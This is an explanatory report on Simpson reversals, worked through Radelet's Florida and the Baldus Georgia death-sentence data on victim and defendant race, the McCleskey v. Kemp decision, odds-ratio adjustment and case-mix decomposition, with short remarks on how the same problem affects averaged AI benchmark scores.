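# Victim-Race Effects and Simpson Reversals in the Evaluation of AI Systems

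## What is a Simpson reversal, and how does the victim's race produce one?

In a Simpson reversal, one group has a higher rate of some outcome than another within every subdivision of the data, but a lower rate when the subdivisions are pooled. Statisticians usually call this Simpson's paradox. The pooled and subdivided figures are consistent with each other, but they can give opposite impressions. A standard example comes from American courts, where a homicide defendant's chance of a death sentence depends heavily on the victim's race.

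The data are Michael Radelet's. In 1981 Radelet, a sociologist, published *Racial Characteristics and the Imposition of the Death Penalty*, a study of homicide cases from 20 Florida counties in 1976 and 1977. He kept only killings between strangers. Radelet and Pierce (1991), in *Choosing Those Who Will Die*, give the reason: courts rarely impose the death penalty on people who kill friends or relatives. That left 326 cases, of which 36 ended in a death sentence. The University of Toronto's *Confounding variables and Simpson’s paradox*, a handout for students, reprints the counts:

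| Death sentences | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| White victim | 19 of 151 (12.6%) | 11 of 63 (17.5%) |
| Black victim | 0 of 9 (0%) | 6 of 103 (5.8%) |
| All cases | 19 of 160 (11.9%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |

The bottom row alone makes Florida's courts look slightly harder on white defendants. But in cases with white victims, Black defendants received death sentences more often than white defendants, by about five percentage points. The same was true in cases with Black victims, where none of the nine white defendants received a death sentence.

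The handout wrongly calls the 326 defendants convicted first-degree murderers. The percentages are shares of all the homicide cases in the sample, many of which never reached a charge of first-degree murder, the charge that carries the death penalty. According to Radelet and Pierce, 85% of the white-victim cases led to an indictment for first-degree murder, compared with 53.6% of the Black-victim cases.

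### Why the order flips

A *stratum* is a subgroup of cases alike in one stated respect, such as all cases with white victims. A group's *stratum rate* is its rate within one stratum, so Black defendants have a stratum rate of 17.5% in white-victim cases. Its *overall rate* is its rate with all strata pooled, as in the bottom row. Its *case mix* is the share of its cases that falls in each stratum, and white and Black defendants have very different case mixes.

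In most killings, the killer and the victim are the same race. Even in this sample of killings between strangers, that was true of 254 of the 326 cases (78%). As a result, 94% of the white defendants had white victims, compared with only 38% of the Black defendants. Death sentences were also more common when the victim was white (30 of 214 cases, or 14.0%) than when the victim was Black (6 of 112, or 5.4%), and this held for both white and Black defendants. Nearly all the white defendants were therefore in the group of cases with the higher death-sentence rate, while most of the Black defendants were in the group with the lower rate.

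The same thing in numbers: a group's overall rate is the average of its stratum rates, weighted by its case mix.

White defendants: 0.944 × 12.6% + 0.056 × 0% = 11.9%

Black defendants: 0.380 × 17.5% + 0.620 × 5.8% = 10.2%

The low rate for killing a Black victim has 62% of the weight in the Black defendants' average but less than 6% in the white defendants' average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) analyses a medical example the same way, treating each group's pooled rate as a weighted average. Because the weights differ between the groups, a group can have the advantage in every stratum and still not have it in the pooled rates. To remove the difference in weights, statisticians compute standardised rates, which apply each group's stratum rates to one common case mix.

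The reversal depends on the gap between the death-sentence rates in white-victim cases (14.0%) and Black-victim cases (5.4%). These are *base rates*, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a group before anything else is taken into account. (The base rate for all 326 cases is 11.0%.) The gap is a *victim-race effect*, a difference in how defendants fare that goes with the race of the victim. A good part of it arose before any trial. The indictment percentages work out to about 182 first-degree indictments in white-victim cases and 60 in Black-victim cases. Of those indicted, about 16.5% in white-victim cases and 10% in Black-victim cases received a death sentence. The overall ratio of roughly 2.6 to 1 is therefore the product of a factor of about 1.6 at the indictment and another of about 1.6 afterwards.

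The difference in rates may not be an effect of the victim's race itself. Killings of white victims might, for instance, have happened more often during robberies, a possibility that larger studies in Florida and Georgia examined with much more information about each case. The reversal occurs either way, because it depends only on the difference in rates between the strata and the difference in case mix between the groups of defendants.

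### Full and partial reversals

In Radelet's table the reversal is complete, because Black defendants have the higher rate in both strata. But this depends on the nine cases with a white defendant and a Black victim. If one of those nine defendants had received a death sentence, the rate for white defendants in that stratum would have been 11.1%, well above the 5.8% for Black defendants, and white defendants' overall rate would have risen to 12.5%. Only the white-victim stratum would then have contradicted the overall comparison. That would be a *partial reversal*, in which some strata contradict the overall comparison and others agree with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a change of direction in all the subgroups as the paradox's distinctive feature, and this report uses "Simpson reversal" only for such complete reversals.

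Nine cases without a death sentence are too few to show much. LibreTexts' *Bias in the Application of the Death Penalty* makes this point with a different selection from Radelet's data, 371 indictments for first-degree murder that include killings of friends and family. None of the eight white defendants with Black victims in that selection received a death sentence, but at the rate for Black defendants, a little under 6%, one would expect only about half a death sentence among eight people. Similarly, if each of the nine defendants in the table above had faced a 5.8% chance, the probability of no death sentences would still have been about 58%. Any evidence in the table of harsher treatment of Black defendants comes almost entirely from the white-victim cases.

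The reversal also appears in the LibreTexts selection, though the overall difference nearly disappears. White defendants have the higher rate overall (10.7% to 10.2%) but the lower rate where the victim was white (11.2% to 18.6%). Because the two selections share many of the same cases, the LibreTexts result is a check on Radelet's choice to keep only cases between strangers, not a second piece of evidence.

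The University of Toronto handout also covers a partial reversal in Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions. The university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. In the six largest majors the gap was wider, 44% to 30%. Yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six, by as much as 82% to 62% in one of them, while men were ahead in the other two by three or four points. Differences in case mix again produced the overall gap. More than half the men had applied to the two majors that were easiest to enter, and more than 90% of the women had applied to the four that were harder. These six majors don't meet the strict definition of Simpson's paradox because men were ahead in two of them, although people often cite Berkeley as the textbook example.

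### Odds, odds ratios and adjustment

Research on death sentencing often reports odds ratios instead of differences between percentages. The *odds* of an outcome are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it. In the white-victim stratum, 11 Black defendants received a death sentence and 52 did not, so their odds were 11/52, or 0.212. For white defendants, the odds were 19/132, or 0.144. An *odds ratio* is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, here 0.212/0.144, or 1.47. A value above 1 means higher odds for Black defendants. For all cases together, the ratio is (17/149)/(19/141), or 0.85. Lecture notes from Stanford University describe the paradox as the odds ratio moving from one side of 1 to the other when the victim's race is added. In the Black-victim stratum, the ratio has no finite value because its denominator, the white defendants' odds, is zero.

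An odds ratio compares odds, but readers often mistake it for a ratio of probabilities. The probabilities in the white-victim stratum were 17.5% and 12.6%, a ratio of 1.39. The two measures are close when an outcome is rare but can differ widely when it is common. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% multiplies the probability by 1.6 and the odds by 4.

"Adjusting for" the victim's race means comparing defendants as though their victims had been of the same race. With several variables at once, researchers usually do this by logistic regression, which calculates the odds in each kind of case by multiplication. For Radelet's table, the model starts with odds of about 0.0375 for white defendants with Black victims, then multiplies them by about 3.76 if the victim was white and by about 1.55 if the defendant was Black. These three values make the observed sentences most probable under the model.

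The model gives a white defendant with a white victim odds of 0.0375 × 3.76, or 0.141, where 3.76 is the adjusted odds ratio for the victim's race. For a Black defendant with a white victim, it multiplies those odds by 1.55, the adjusted odds ratio for the defendant's race, to get 0.219. Dividing each of these odds by one plus itself gives probabilities of 12.4% and 18.0%, close to the 12.6% and 17.5% in the table. The unadjusted odds ratio for the defendant's race was 0.85, so adjustment reverses the direction of the effect. The 3.76 agrees with a published reanalysis by the statisticians Agresti and Finlay, which Radelet and Pierce quote.

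This model assumes that being Black multiplies a defendant's odds of a death sentence by the same amount whether the victim was white or Black, and nine cases are too few to test that assumption. The model estimates that those nine white defendants each had about a 3.6% chance of a death sentence, but this estimate depends more on the pattern in the other 317 cases than on the outcomes of the nine.

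The sample is also small. The 95% interval around the white-victim odds ratio of 1.47 runs from roughly 0.65 to 3.3, so the data are compatible with no difference between Black and white defendants, or even with a modest one in the other direction. The effect of the victim's race is better supported, with an unadjusted odds ratio of 2.9 and an interval from about 1.2 to 7.1. Radelet concluded that the effect of the defendant's race was not statistically significant. In 1986 Pomer argued that the evidence of bias against Black defendants was stronger than Radelet had claimed. Pomer may have been right about Florida, but the 326 cases can't settle it. The reversal certainly appears in those cases, but it is only suggestive evidence of how Florida's courts treated Black defendants in general.

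### History and later uses

The pattern is much older than Radelet's study. Karl Pearson described something like it in 1899, and George Udny Yule wrote about it four years later. In *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*, Yule distinguished the "total" association between two attributes from the "partial" associations that remain within subgroups, and recommended using the partial ones to test explanations. For example, some people argued that vaccination only appeared to protect against smallpox because the classes who got vaccinated had better sanitation. Yule pointed out that one could check this by looking only at people who lived in sanitary conditions, or only at people who did not.

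Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, has an example in which pooling two groups creates an association that neither group shows on its own. In an imaginary population, half of the males and a tenth of the females have some attribute, regardless of whether their parents have it. When father-son and mother-daughter records are pooled in equal numbers, 43% of the children of parents with the attribute have it themselves, against 24% of the other children. The attribute looks inherited, but the association comes entirely from the difference between the sexes.

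In the best-known example from Edward Simpson's 1951 paper, which gave the paradox its name, a treatment's advantage disappears in the pooled data but does not reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces the numbers, for 52 patients. Treated patients had a higher success rate than untreated patients among men (61% against 57%) and among women (44% against 40%), but in the pooled data both rates were exactly 50%. Colin Blyth coined the term "Simpson's paradox" in 1972, and *The quantification of Simpson’s paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* credits him with showing that pooled data could even make such a treatment look strongly harmful. Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen had already set an outright reversal as an exercise for logic students in 1934.

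Evaluators of AI systems face the same problem because they also compare groups, or rival systems, whose cases differ. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for language models, and found that where performance was uneven across topics, trimming the over-represented topics changed the overall scores substantially. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) invokes Simpson's paradox, although its results show an average hiding differences rather than a Simpson reversal. Its pooled results showed no side effects from training models to be less biased in one respect, but results split by context showed bias getting worse in ambiguous situations for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

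## What do the Florida and Georgia death-sentence studies show?

Radelet's 326 cases were too few to settle how Florida treated Black and white defendants whose victims were of the same race. Two other studies were larger. Radelet and Pierce covered twelve years of Florida homicides. In Georgia, the law professor David Baldus and his colleagues Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth gathered much fuller information on nearly 2,500 homicide cases from the 1970s. The Georgia study became the main evidence in a Supreme Court case, where lawyers and judges examined it in detail.

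### Matching death sentences to homicides

A count of death sentences means little without a count of the killings that could have led to one. Radelet and Pierce counted killings using the Supplemental Homicide Reports, short records that local police send to the FBI. The reports listed 15,126 Florida homicides from 1976 to 1987. The researchers removed 205 deaths that were not crimes, such as hunting accidents, and 529 cases in which police officers or citizens had shot a felon. The original file had one record per victim, so a person with a single death sentence for two murders would have appeared as a 50% rate. They rearranged the file to have one record per offender. Finally, they removed 4,207 homicides for which the police had no suspect, which left 10,142. If Florida's police tried harder to solve the killings of white people, the study would not capture that difference.

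The death sentences came from a file that Radelet had built over a decade from court papers, news reports and questionnaires to prisoners and their lawyers. It held 413 death sentences for killings in those twelve years. Because the police records contain no names, the two researchers printed both lists and matched cases by hand on the county and month of the killing, the weapon, and the age, race and sex of the people involved. They matched 368 (89%) and dropped the other 45. Most of the failed matches came from errors and gaps in the police records, and neither the suspect's race nor the victim's made a match more or less likely.

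| Death sentences, Florida 1976–1987 | White suspects | Black suspects |
|---|---|---|
| White victim | 227 of 4,645 (4.9%) | 92 of 731 (12.6%) |
| Black victim | 9 of 264 (3.4%) | 36 of 4,428 (0.8%) |
| All cases | 239 of 4,932 (4.8%) | 129 of 5,158 (2.5%) |

The people in the table are suspects, some of whom were never arrested. The bottom row includes a few cases in which the victim's race was unknown or neither white nor Black.

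Overall, white suspects received death sentences at nearly twice the rate of Black suspects. When the victim was white, however, Black suspects had a rate 2.6 times as high as white suspects. When the victim was Black, white suspects had the higher rate, by a factor of about four. This is a partial reversal, because only one stratum contradicts the overall comparison. It arises in the same way as in Radelet's earlier table. About 95% of the white suspects had white victims, compared with 14% of the Black suspects, and killings of white people led to a death sentence about six times as often as killings of Black people (5.9% against 1.0%).

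The death-sentence rate for white suspects with Black victims is more reliable than it was in 1981, when it was based on nine cases and no death sentences. Radelet and Pierce warn that one or two more or fewer death sentences would still change the percentage noticeably. But seven of the current nine would have to be removed before the rate fell below the 0.8% for Black suspects. The odds ratio between the two groups is 4.3, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 9. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the higher rate among these white suspects, although a difference in the kinds of killing may explain it.

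### The table that textbooks use

Most students meet these data in a smaller table of 674 cases, which the statistician Alan Agresti made popular through his textbooks. There the reversal is complete. The numbers match one part of the Florida study, in which Radelet and Pierce separated murders of several people from murders of one:

| Death sentences, multiple murders only | White suspects | Black suspects |
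|---|---|---|
| White victims | 53 of 467 (11.3%) | 11 of 48 (22.9%) |
| Black victims | 0 of 16 (0%) | 4 of 143 (2.8%) |
| All 674 cases | 53 of 483 (11.0%) | 15 of 191 (7.9%) |

As in the 1981 table, though, the Black-victim row depends on very few people. If the 16 white suspects had each faced the same 2.8% chance of a death sentence as Black suspects, the probability that none would be sentenced to death would have been about 64%. All nine white suspects whom Florida sentenced to death for killing a Black person had killed only one person. Among single murders with Black victims, 3.6% of white suspects were sentenced to death, compared with 0.7% of Black suspects, so the reversal in those 9,385 cases is partial.

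The table covers only multiple murders, but some teaching materials omit this. *Three-Way Table*, Lin's lecture slides based on Agresti's 1996 textbook, describes the 674 as defendants in indictments for multiple murder, which is slightly inaccurate because the records are of suspects, not indictments. asbio's *Florida state death penalty data*, the help page for a dataset in the statistical language R, calls them "674 homicide trials". Massey University's *Practical Exercise* describes the same counts only as data on murderers and the death penalty in Florida.

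Because of this omission, a student could easily conclude that about one homicide case in ten ended in a death sentence, when the figure for all cases with a suspect was 3.6%. The student would also conclude that Black defendants fared worse whatever the victim's race. The full Florida data show this only for white victims, and much of that difference has another explanation.

### What remains after adjustment in Florida

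That explanation is felony murder, which here means a killing during another serious crime, such as robbery or rape. In Florida, 12.1% of felony murders led to a death sentence, compared with 1.2% of other killings. Felony murders also made up very different shares of the four groups of cases. The counts below exclude cases whose circumstances the police did not classify.

| Death sentences | Felony killings | Other killings |
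|---|---|---|
| Black suspect, white victim | 76 of 415 (18.3%) | 8 of 248 (3.2%) |
| White suspect, white victim | 109 of 725 (15.0%) | 64 of 3,418 (1.9%) |
| White suspect, Black victim | 5 of 73 (6.8%) | 0 of 168 (0%) |
| Black suspect, Black victim | 13 of 468 (2.8%) | 17 of 3,655 (0.5%) |

Among killings of white victims, 63% of those with a Black suspect were felony killings, compared with only 17% of those with a white suspect. This difference accounts for most of the gap between 12.6% and 4.9%. If 63% of the white suspects' cases had been felony killings, and their rates had stayed at 15.0% for felony killings and 1.9% for other killings, their combined rate would have been about 10%, not far below the rate for Black suspects.

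Felonies explain much less of the victim-race effect. Among felony killings, 16.2% of the white-victim cases and 3.3% of the Black-victim cases ended in a death sentence. Among other killings, the rates were 2.0% and 0.4%. Radelet and Pierce write that the racial patterns "gain strength" when one takes felonies into account. The difference in percentage points does grow, from about 5 overall to about 13 among felony killings. But the ratio falls from about six to between four and five, so felonies do explain a little of the effect.

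Radelet and Pierce tested other possible explanations one at a time, and none explained the gap any better. Among killings by strangers, 11.4% of white-victim cases and 2.1% of Black-victim cases led to a death sentence. For female victims, the figures were 9.7% and 1.8%. The gap also appeared in killings with and without guns, and in both rural and urban counties. The highest rate in the study was for Black suspects whose victims were white women, at 24.4% (38 of 156).

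The researchers then included all the variables in one logistic regression on 8,133 cases. The odds ratio for a white victim was 3.42. Only an accompanying felony had a larger one, at 4.95. A second victim multiplied the odds by 3.13, and killing a stranger by 2.86. The suspect's race had no statistically significant effect. The odds ratio for Black suspects was about 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.7, which is consistent with a moderate effect in either direction. The interval for the victim's race runs from about 2.1 to 5.7, which excludes 1, the value for no effect.

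Radelet and Pierce also tested for an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the suspect's race depended on the victim's race, and found none that was statistically significant. The raw table does show such a pattern, since Black suspects did worse when the victim was white, and white suspects did worse when the victim was Black. But these were all interracial killings, which were more often felonies and more often committed by strangers. Once the model accounts for that, little may be left for an interaction to explain. The test also had little chance of detecting anything but a very large interaction, because there were only nine death sentences for white suspects with Black victims.

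Radelet and Pierce adopted their method from an earlier Florida study by Samuel Gross and Robert Mauro, which found an odds ratio of 4.8 for the victim's race. The closeness of the two results is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Gross and Mauro used the same police reports for 1976 to 1980, a period within that of the later study.

The police reports also give only the weapon, the circumstances and a few facts about the people. They omit the suspect's criminal record, the strength of the evidence and the brutality of the killing. Even the felony label may not be neutral. In a separate study of 1,017 Florida cases, Radelet and Pierce found that police and court records classified the killing differently in 17% of cases. Court records were most likely to upgrade a killing to a felony, and least likely to downgrade it, when the suspect was Black and the victim white. If prosecutors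 apply the label more readily in such cases, a study that adjusts for the label in court records will hide part of the unequal treatment. The 1991 study largely avoids this problem because it used the police's label.

### The Georgia study

Baldus and his colleagues set out to fill these gaps. They recorded hundreds of facts about each case and took account of 230 variables that might have explained the racial differences. Their figures are best known from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), which summarises them:

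| Georgia, 1970s | Death sentence | Prosecutor sought death |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 22% | 70% |
| White defendant, white victim | 8% | 32% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 3% | 19% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 1% | 15% |

In Georgia, 7% of white defendants and 4% of Black defendants received a death sentence overall. The rate was 11% in cases with white victims and 1% in cases with Black victims. As in Florida, the comparison between white and Black defendants reverses in cases with white victims but not in those with Black victims, so the reversal is only partial.

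The right-hand column concerns a choice prosecutors made after a murder conviction. They could ask for a penalty hearing, at which the jury might impose death, or let the defendant receive life imprisonment. Much of the racial pattern was therefore present before any jury considered the sentence, as it was at the indictment stage in Radelet's first study.

The model that became famous adjusted for 39 nonracial variables and gave an odds ratio of 4.3 for a white victim and 1.1 for a Black defendant. The U.S. Supreme Court misread the first figure when it wrote that defendants with white victims were "4.3 times as likely" to receive a death sentence. Radelet and Pierce correctly report it as a ratio of odds, which is close to a ratio of probabilities when death sentences are rare. If 1% of some kind of Black-victim case end in a death sentence, an odds ratio of 4.3 implies 4.2% for similar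 white-victim cases, or about four times the rate. But if 14.4% of the Black-victim cases end in a death sentence, the same odds ratio implies 42%, or just under three times the rate.

Justice William Brennan, who dissented, repeated the phrase but also gave a figure that compares probabilities. Georgia's juries imposed death in 11% of white-victim cases, and Brennan put the rate in equally serious Black-victim cases at 5%, so a death sentence was 2.2 times as likely when the victim was white. The two ratios come from separate calculations, so the confusion over odds does not explain the whole difference between them. The 2.2 figure is more useful for a reader who wants to know how much the victim's race changed a defendant's chances on average.

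The effect of the victim's race varied across the eight ranges into which Baldus sorted cases by seriousness. None of the 88 cases in the two least serious ranges ended in a death sentence, while 88% of those in the most serious range did. Baldus told the trial court that in the most serious cases "the race effects go away". They were largest in the middle ranges, where prosecutors and juries had a real choice. There, 34.4% of white-victim cases and 14.4% of Black-victim cases ended in a death sentence. Brennan connected this pattern with a theory from Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who studied American juries in the 1960s. They held that jurors seldom defy clear evidence but are free to follow their sympathies in close cases, often without noticing.

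In the middle range, about 34 of every 100 white-victim cases ended in a death sentence, while 14 of every 100 comparable Black-victim cases did. Brennan concluded that 20 of the 34 condemned defendants, or 59%, would have avoided a death sentence if their victims had been Black. That follows if the two sets of cases were comparable, but there is no way to tell from these figures which defendants were among the 20.

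### The objections

In 1978 a jury in Fulton County, Georgia, convicted Warren McCleskey, a Black man, of helping rob a furniture store and killing a white police officer. McCleskey received a death sentence and used the Baldus study to argue in federal court that Georgia's system discriminated by race.

The District Court heard the experts and rejected the study, finding its data incomplete. In many cases the researchers could not find out whether there had been a penalty hearing, and in some they did not know the race of one of several victims or whether the prosecutor had offered a plea bargain. The court also thought that the questionnaires failed to capture how bad each crime was. Brennan replied that a regression needs to include only the major factors. Baldus had also run further analyses to meet the court's criticisms, and all confirmed the original result.

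Another complaint was that the models were unstable, since the statistical significance of race dropped sharply when the researchers added 20 variables to the 230. This is a fair reason not to treat 4.3 as a precise figure. It is weaker evidence that race has no effect, because adding variables that overlap with race makes the estimate of its effect less certain, whether or not race matters.

The District Court misread the largest model's *r²*, which was just under 0.5, as meaning that the model "does not predict the outcome in half of the cases". *r²* is the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, not the share of cases it predicts correctly. About 5% of the Georgia defendants received a death sentence, so a prediction that none would receive one would have been right about 95% of the time, with an *r²* of zero.

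The more serious difficulty is that murders of white people may have been worse in ways that nobody recorded, in which case juries could have ignored race and still produced the same figures. Georgia's expert looked for signs of this among defendants who had received life sentences. The expert reasoned that if juries imposed death for less serious murders when the victim was white, the life-sentence cases with Black victims should be more serious than those with white victims. In fact, the white-victim cases had more aggravating features.

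That test is inconclusive. If white-victim murders were more serious in general, those that ended in life sentences could also be more serious, even if juries were quicker to impose death when the victim was white. Justice Harry Blackmun, another dissenter, pointed out that the state had never compared cases of equal severity. McCleskey's experts had made that comparison and still found the gap.

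In the middle range, the death-sentence rate was 2.4 times as high when the victim was white. A single unrecorded yes-or-no factor could explain this whole gap only if it were at least 2.4 times as common in the white-victim cases and multiplied the chance of a death sentence by at least 2.4. It is hard to think of such a factor after adjustment for 230 variables. Several weaker factors are easier to imagine, and together they might account for part of the gap.

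The last objection, which Baldus accepted, was that statistics about Georgia could not prove what had happened to McCleskey. Radelet and Pierce compare this to the case of a smoker with cancer, who cannot prove that cigarettes caused the illness, though people rightly act on the statistics about smoking. The comparison works well for public policy but less well in a court that has to decide whether particular officials discriminated against a particular defendant.

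### What the Supreme Court decided

On April 22, 1987, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four. The majority assumed that the study was statistically valid, rather than adopting the District Court's criticisms of it, and held that McCleskey's claims failed anyway.

McCleskey's first claim relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The Court had accepted statistics as proof of discrimination in hiring and jury-pool selection, but Powell wrote that those cases differed because they involved fewer decision-makers and fewer relevant factors, and because an employer can be asked to explain the numbers. The Baldus figures combined the decisions of hundreds of juries, and jurors do not have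 to justify their verdicts.

Blackmun answered that this overlooked the prosecutors. A single office in Fulton County decided which murderers should face a penalty hearing, and its head testified that it had no written guidelines for doing so. Of 17 people charged there with killing a police officer between 1973 and 1979, only McCleskey received a death sentence. The only other defendant to reach a penalty hearing, whose victim was a Black officer, received life imprisonment. Seventeen cases prove little, but Blackmun thought the evidence as a whole was enough to require an explanation from the state.

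The other claim was under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments. The majority held that the study did not show "a constitutionally significant risk of racial bias". Powell was also concerned that if the claim succeeded, defendants could challenge other penalties, including over disparities by sex or even facial appearance. Brennan called this "a fear of too much justice". In Brennan's view, earlier decisions had required defendants to show only a substantial risk of arbitrary sentencing, never that bias had affected their own sentence, and McCleskey had documented that risk better than anyone before.

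Justice John Paul Stevens took a narrower view. He argued that Georgia could keep the death penalty for only the most serious murders, where race made little difference. Powell replied that there would still be borderline cases to dispute, just among more serious murders. Stevens would also have sent the case back for a ruling on whether the study was valid. The Court assumed that Baldus's numbers were right and ruled on what a defendant must prove, so its decision settles very little about the statistics.

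### Evidence since 1987

In 1990 the General Accounting Office, Congress's investigative agency, reviewed 28 studies of race and death sentencing. As Radelet and Pierce quote it, the review found "a strong race of victim influence", while the influence of the defendant's race was "not as clear cut". The studies were not all independent, since eleven used Florida data and seven of those drew on essentially the same set of cases.

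Some of the studies found less evidence of bias. Steven Arkin examined murder prosecutions around Miami and found no conclusive evidence of racial bias, but his data included only ten death sentences. Gross and Mauro later noticed that just one of his 138 cases with Black victims had ended in a death sentence, and that the defendant in that case had also pleaded guilty to murdering two white people. Arkin's study is better read as too small to detect much than as evidence against the effect.

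More recent studies have found a pattern similar to the review's. Phillips (2009), in *Status Disparities in the Capital of Capital Punishment*, lists several later studies in which the killers of white victims and of women were more likely to be sentenced to death. Phillips also notes that researchers had largely neglected the victim's social status, which could be part of what a victim-race effect measures. In an expert report, Baumgartner (2022) followed 408 death-eligible cases through each stage of prosecution. Defendants with white victims were more likely to advance to the next stage, even after adjustment for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, and most of the difference came from prosecutors' decisions.

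Racial disparities can be starker at the local level. Bright (1995) describes a legal challenge from Bay County, Florida, where Black people were 40% of murder victims between 1975 and 1987 but all 17 death sentences were for killing white people. If the victim's race had made no difference and the cases had been otherwise alike, the chance of this result would have been about 1 in 6,000. Florida's Supreme Court nevertheless upheld a refusal to hold a hearing on the evidence.

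Executions show a similar pattern. *Capital Punishment and the Invisible Black Male* reports that the United States executed 1,359 people between 1976 and the end of 2013. Of the 534 white prisoners executed for killing a single person, only nine (1.7%) had killed a Black man. White people seldom kill Black people, so this number would be small in any case, but about 5% of white suspects in the Florida police records had a Black male victim. The comparison is rough because one state's homicides may not match the country's, and it doesn't account for the severity of the crimes.

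Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau followed the defendants in Baldus's data to see whom Georgia eventually executed. The state had executed 22 of the 972 with white victims (2.3%) and 2 of the 1,503 with Black victims (0.13%), a ratio of 17 to 1. The unadjusted ratio for death sentences had been about 11 to 1, which suggests that the disparity grew after sentencing. The growth could easily be due to chance, because there were only two executions in the Black-victim group and the 95% interval for the execution ratio runs from about 4 to 70.

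Powell had written that arguments like McCleskey's belonged in legislatures, and lawmakers took them up. A federal Racial Justice Act, which would have let courts accept statistical patterns as proof of discrimination in capital cases, passed the House of Representatives in 1990 but never became law. California passed its own Racial Justice Act in 2020 and later extended it to older cases, beginning with death sentences. Under the California act, a defendant can establish a violation by showing that courts in the county more often imposed heavier sentences for victims of one race than for victims of another, among defendants who had done similar things and were similarly situated. The defendant need not prove that anyone intended to discriminate, but the claim fails if the prosecution can give race-neutral reasons for the difference. The dispute over severity remains under this law, since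 both sides can still argue about which cases are similar.

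## How does the mix of cases reverse a comparison, and how is it corrected?

In Florida's twelve-year data, Black suspects had a lower overall rate than white suspects, but also a very different case mix. One can calculate how much of the gap comes from this difference, and what the gap would be without it. Both calculations start from the weighted average already applied to Radelet's smaller table. Its general form is:

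overall rate = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …

Here r₁ is the group's rate in the first stratum, m₁ is the share of its cases in that stratum, and so on. The shares add up to 1. With the counts from Radelet and Pierce, the formula gives:

White suspects: 0.946 × 4.89% + 0.054 × 3.41% = 4.81%

Black suspects: 0.142 × 12.59% + 0.858 × 0.81% = 2.48%

Black suspects were therefore 2.3 points below white suspects. (The cells add up to 4,909 white and 5,159 Black suspects, slightly different from the published totals for all cases.)

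### When a reversal is possible

If two groups have the same case mix, a Simpson reversal is impossible. Call the second group's stratum rates s₁ and s₂. Because the weights are the same, the difference between the two overall rates is m₁(r₁ − s₁) + m₂(r₂ − s₂). When the first group's rate is higher in both strata, both brackets are positive, and so is their weighted sum. The argument works for any number of strata. Randomised medical trials are valuable partly for this reason, because in a large trial the treated and untreated patients have nearly the same mix of ages, sexes and other characteristics.

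A partial reversal can occur even when the groups have the same mix of cases. If one group is higher than another in one stratum and lower in the other, any overall difference contradicts one of the strata. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox: A Singularity of Statistical and Inductive Inference*, list the 27 ways in which one group can be higher than, equal to or lower than another in two strata and in the pooled data. They count only four as Simpson's paradox: two full reversals, and two in which a difference found in both strata disappears on pooling. Their definition excludes the pattern in Florida's twelve-year data, where the difference changes direction between strata.

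A Simpson reversal requires the groups to have different case mixes, but different mixes don't always produce one. A group's overall rate always lies between its lowest and highest stratum rates. If one group's lowest rate is above the other group's highest, no case mix can reverse their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the ranges overlap, some pair of case mixes will produce a reversal.

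With two strata, the difference in case mix needed to reverse a comparison is easy to calculate. In Radelet's 326 cases, where the reversal was complete, the share of cases with white victims was 56.4 points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. Averaging the two groups' rates gives 15.0% for white-victim cases and 2.9% for Black-victim cases, a gap of 12.1 points. The difference in case mix therefore raised white defendants' overall rate, relative to Black defendants', by 0.564 × 12.1, or 6.8 points. Within the strata, Black defendants' rates were higher by 4.9 and 5.8 points, which average 5.2 when weighted by the mean of the two case mixes. Subtracting 5.2 from 6.8 leaves white defendants' overall rate 1.6 points higher. If the two shares had differed by less than about 43 points around the same mean, there would have been no reversal.

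Few sets of random numbers meet these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which at most about 3% of tables showed a reversal. This figure is a poor guide to how often reversals occur in real data, because real case mixes are not random and researchers can divide the same cases in many ways.

The two groups can also be one system at two different times. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, give the example of an online service that runs on two data centres. One centre improves from 40 successes in 50 requests to 45 in 50, and the other from 10 in 20 to 55 in 100. But the service's overall success rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7%, because the weaker centre's share of the requests rises from 29% to 67%. (The paper's table misprints 45 in 50 as 95%.)

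### Splitting the Florida gap in two

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the gap between two groups' overall rates into a part due to case mix and a part due to differences within strata. Keiding and Clayton (2014) give the formula in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*. The part due to differences within strata is the difference between the two groups' rates in each stratum, weighted by the average share of their cases in that stratum and summed over all strata. The part due to case mix is the difference between the two groups' shares in each stratum, weighted by the average of their rates and summed in the same way.

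In Florida, Black suspects' rate was 7.70 points higher than white suspects' when the victim was white, and 2.60 points lower when the victim was Black. The share of cases with white victims was 0.805 lower for Black suspects than for white suspects, so the share with Black victims was 0.805 higher. White-victim cases have an average share of 0.544 and an average rate of 8.74%, and Black-victim cases have an average share of 0.456 and an average rate of 2.11%.

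| Black minus white, in points | White victims | Black victims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within strata | 7.70 × 0.544 = +4.2 | −2.60 × 0.456 = −1.2 | +3.0 |
| Case mix | −0.805 × 8.74 = −7.0 | 0.805 × 2.11 = +1.7 | −5.3 |
| Overall gap | | | −2.3 |

Case mix alone would have put Black suspects 5.3 points below white suspects, and the differences within strata offset 3.0 points of that.

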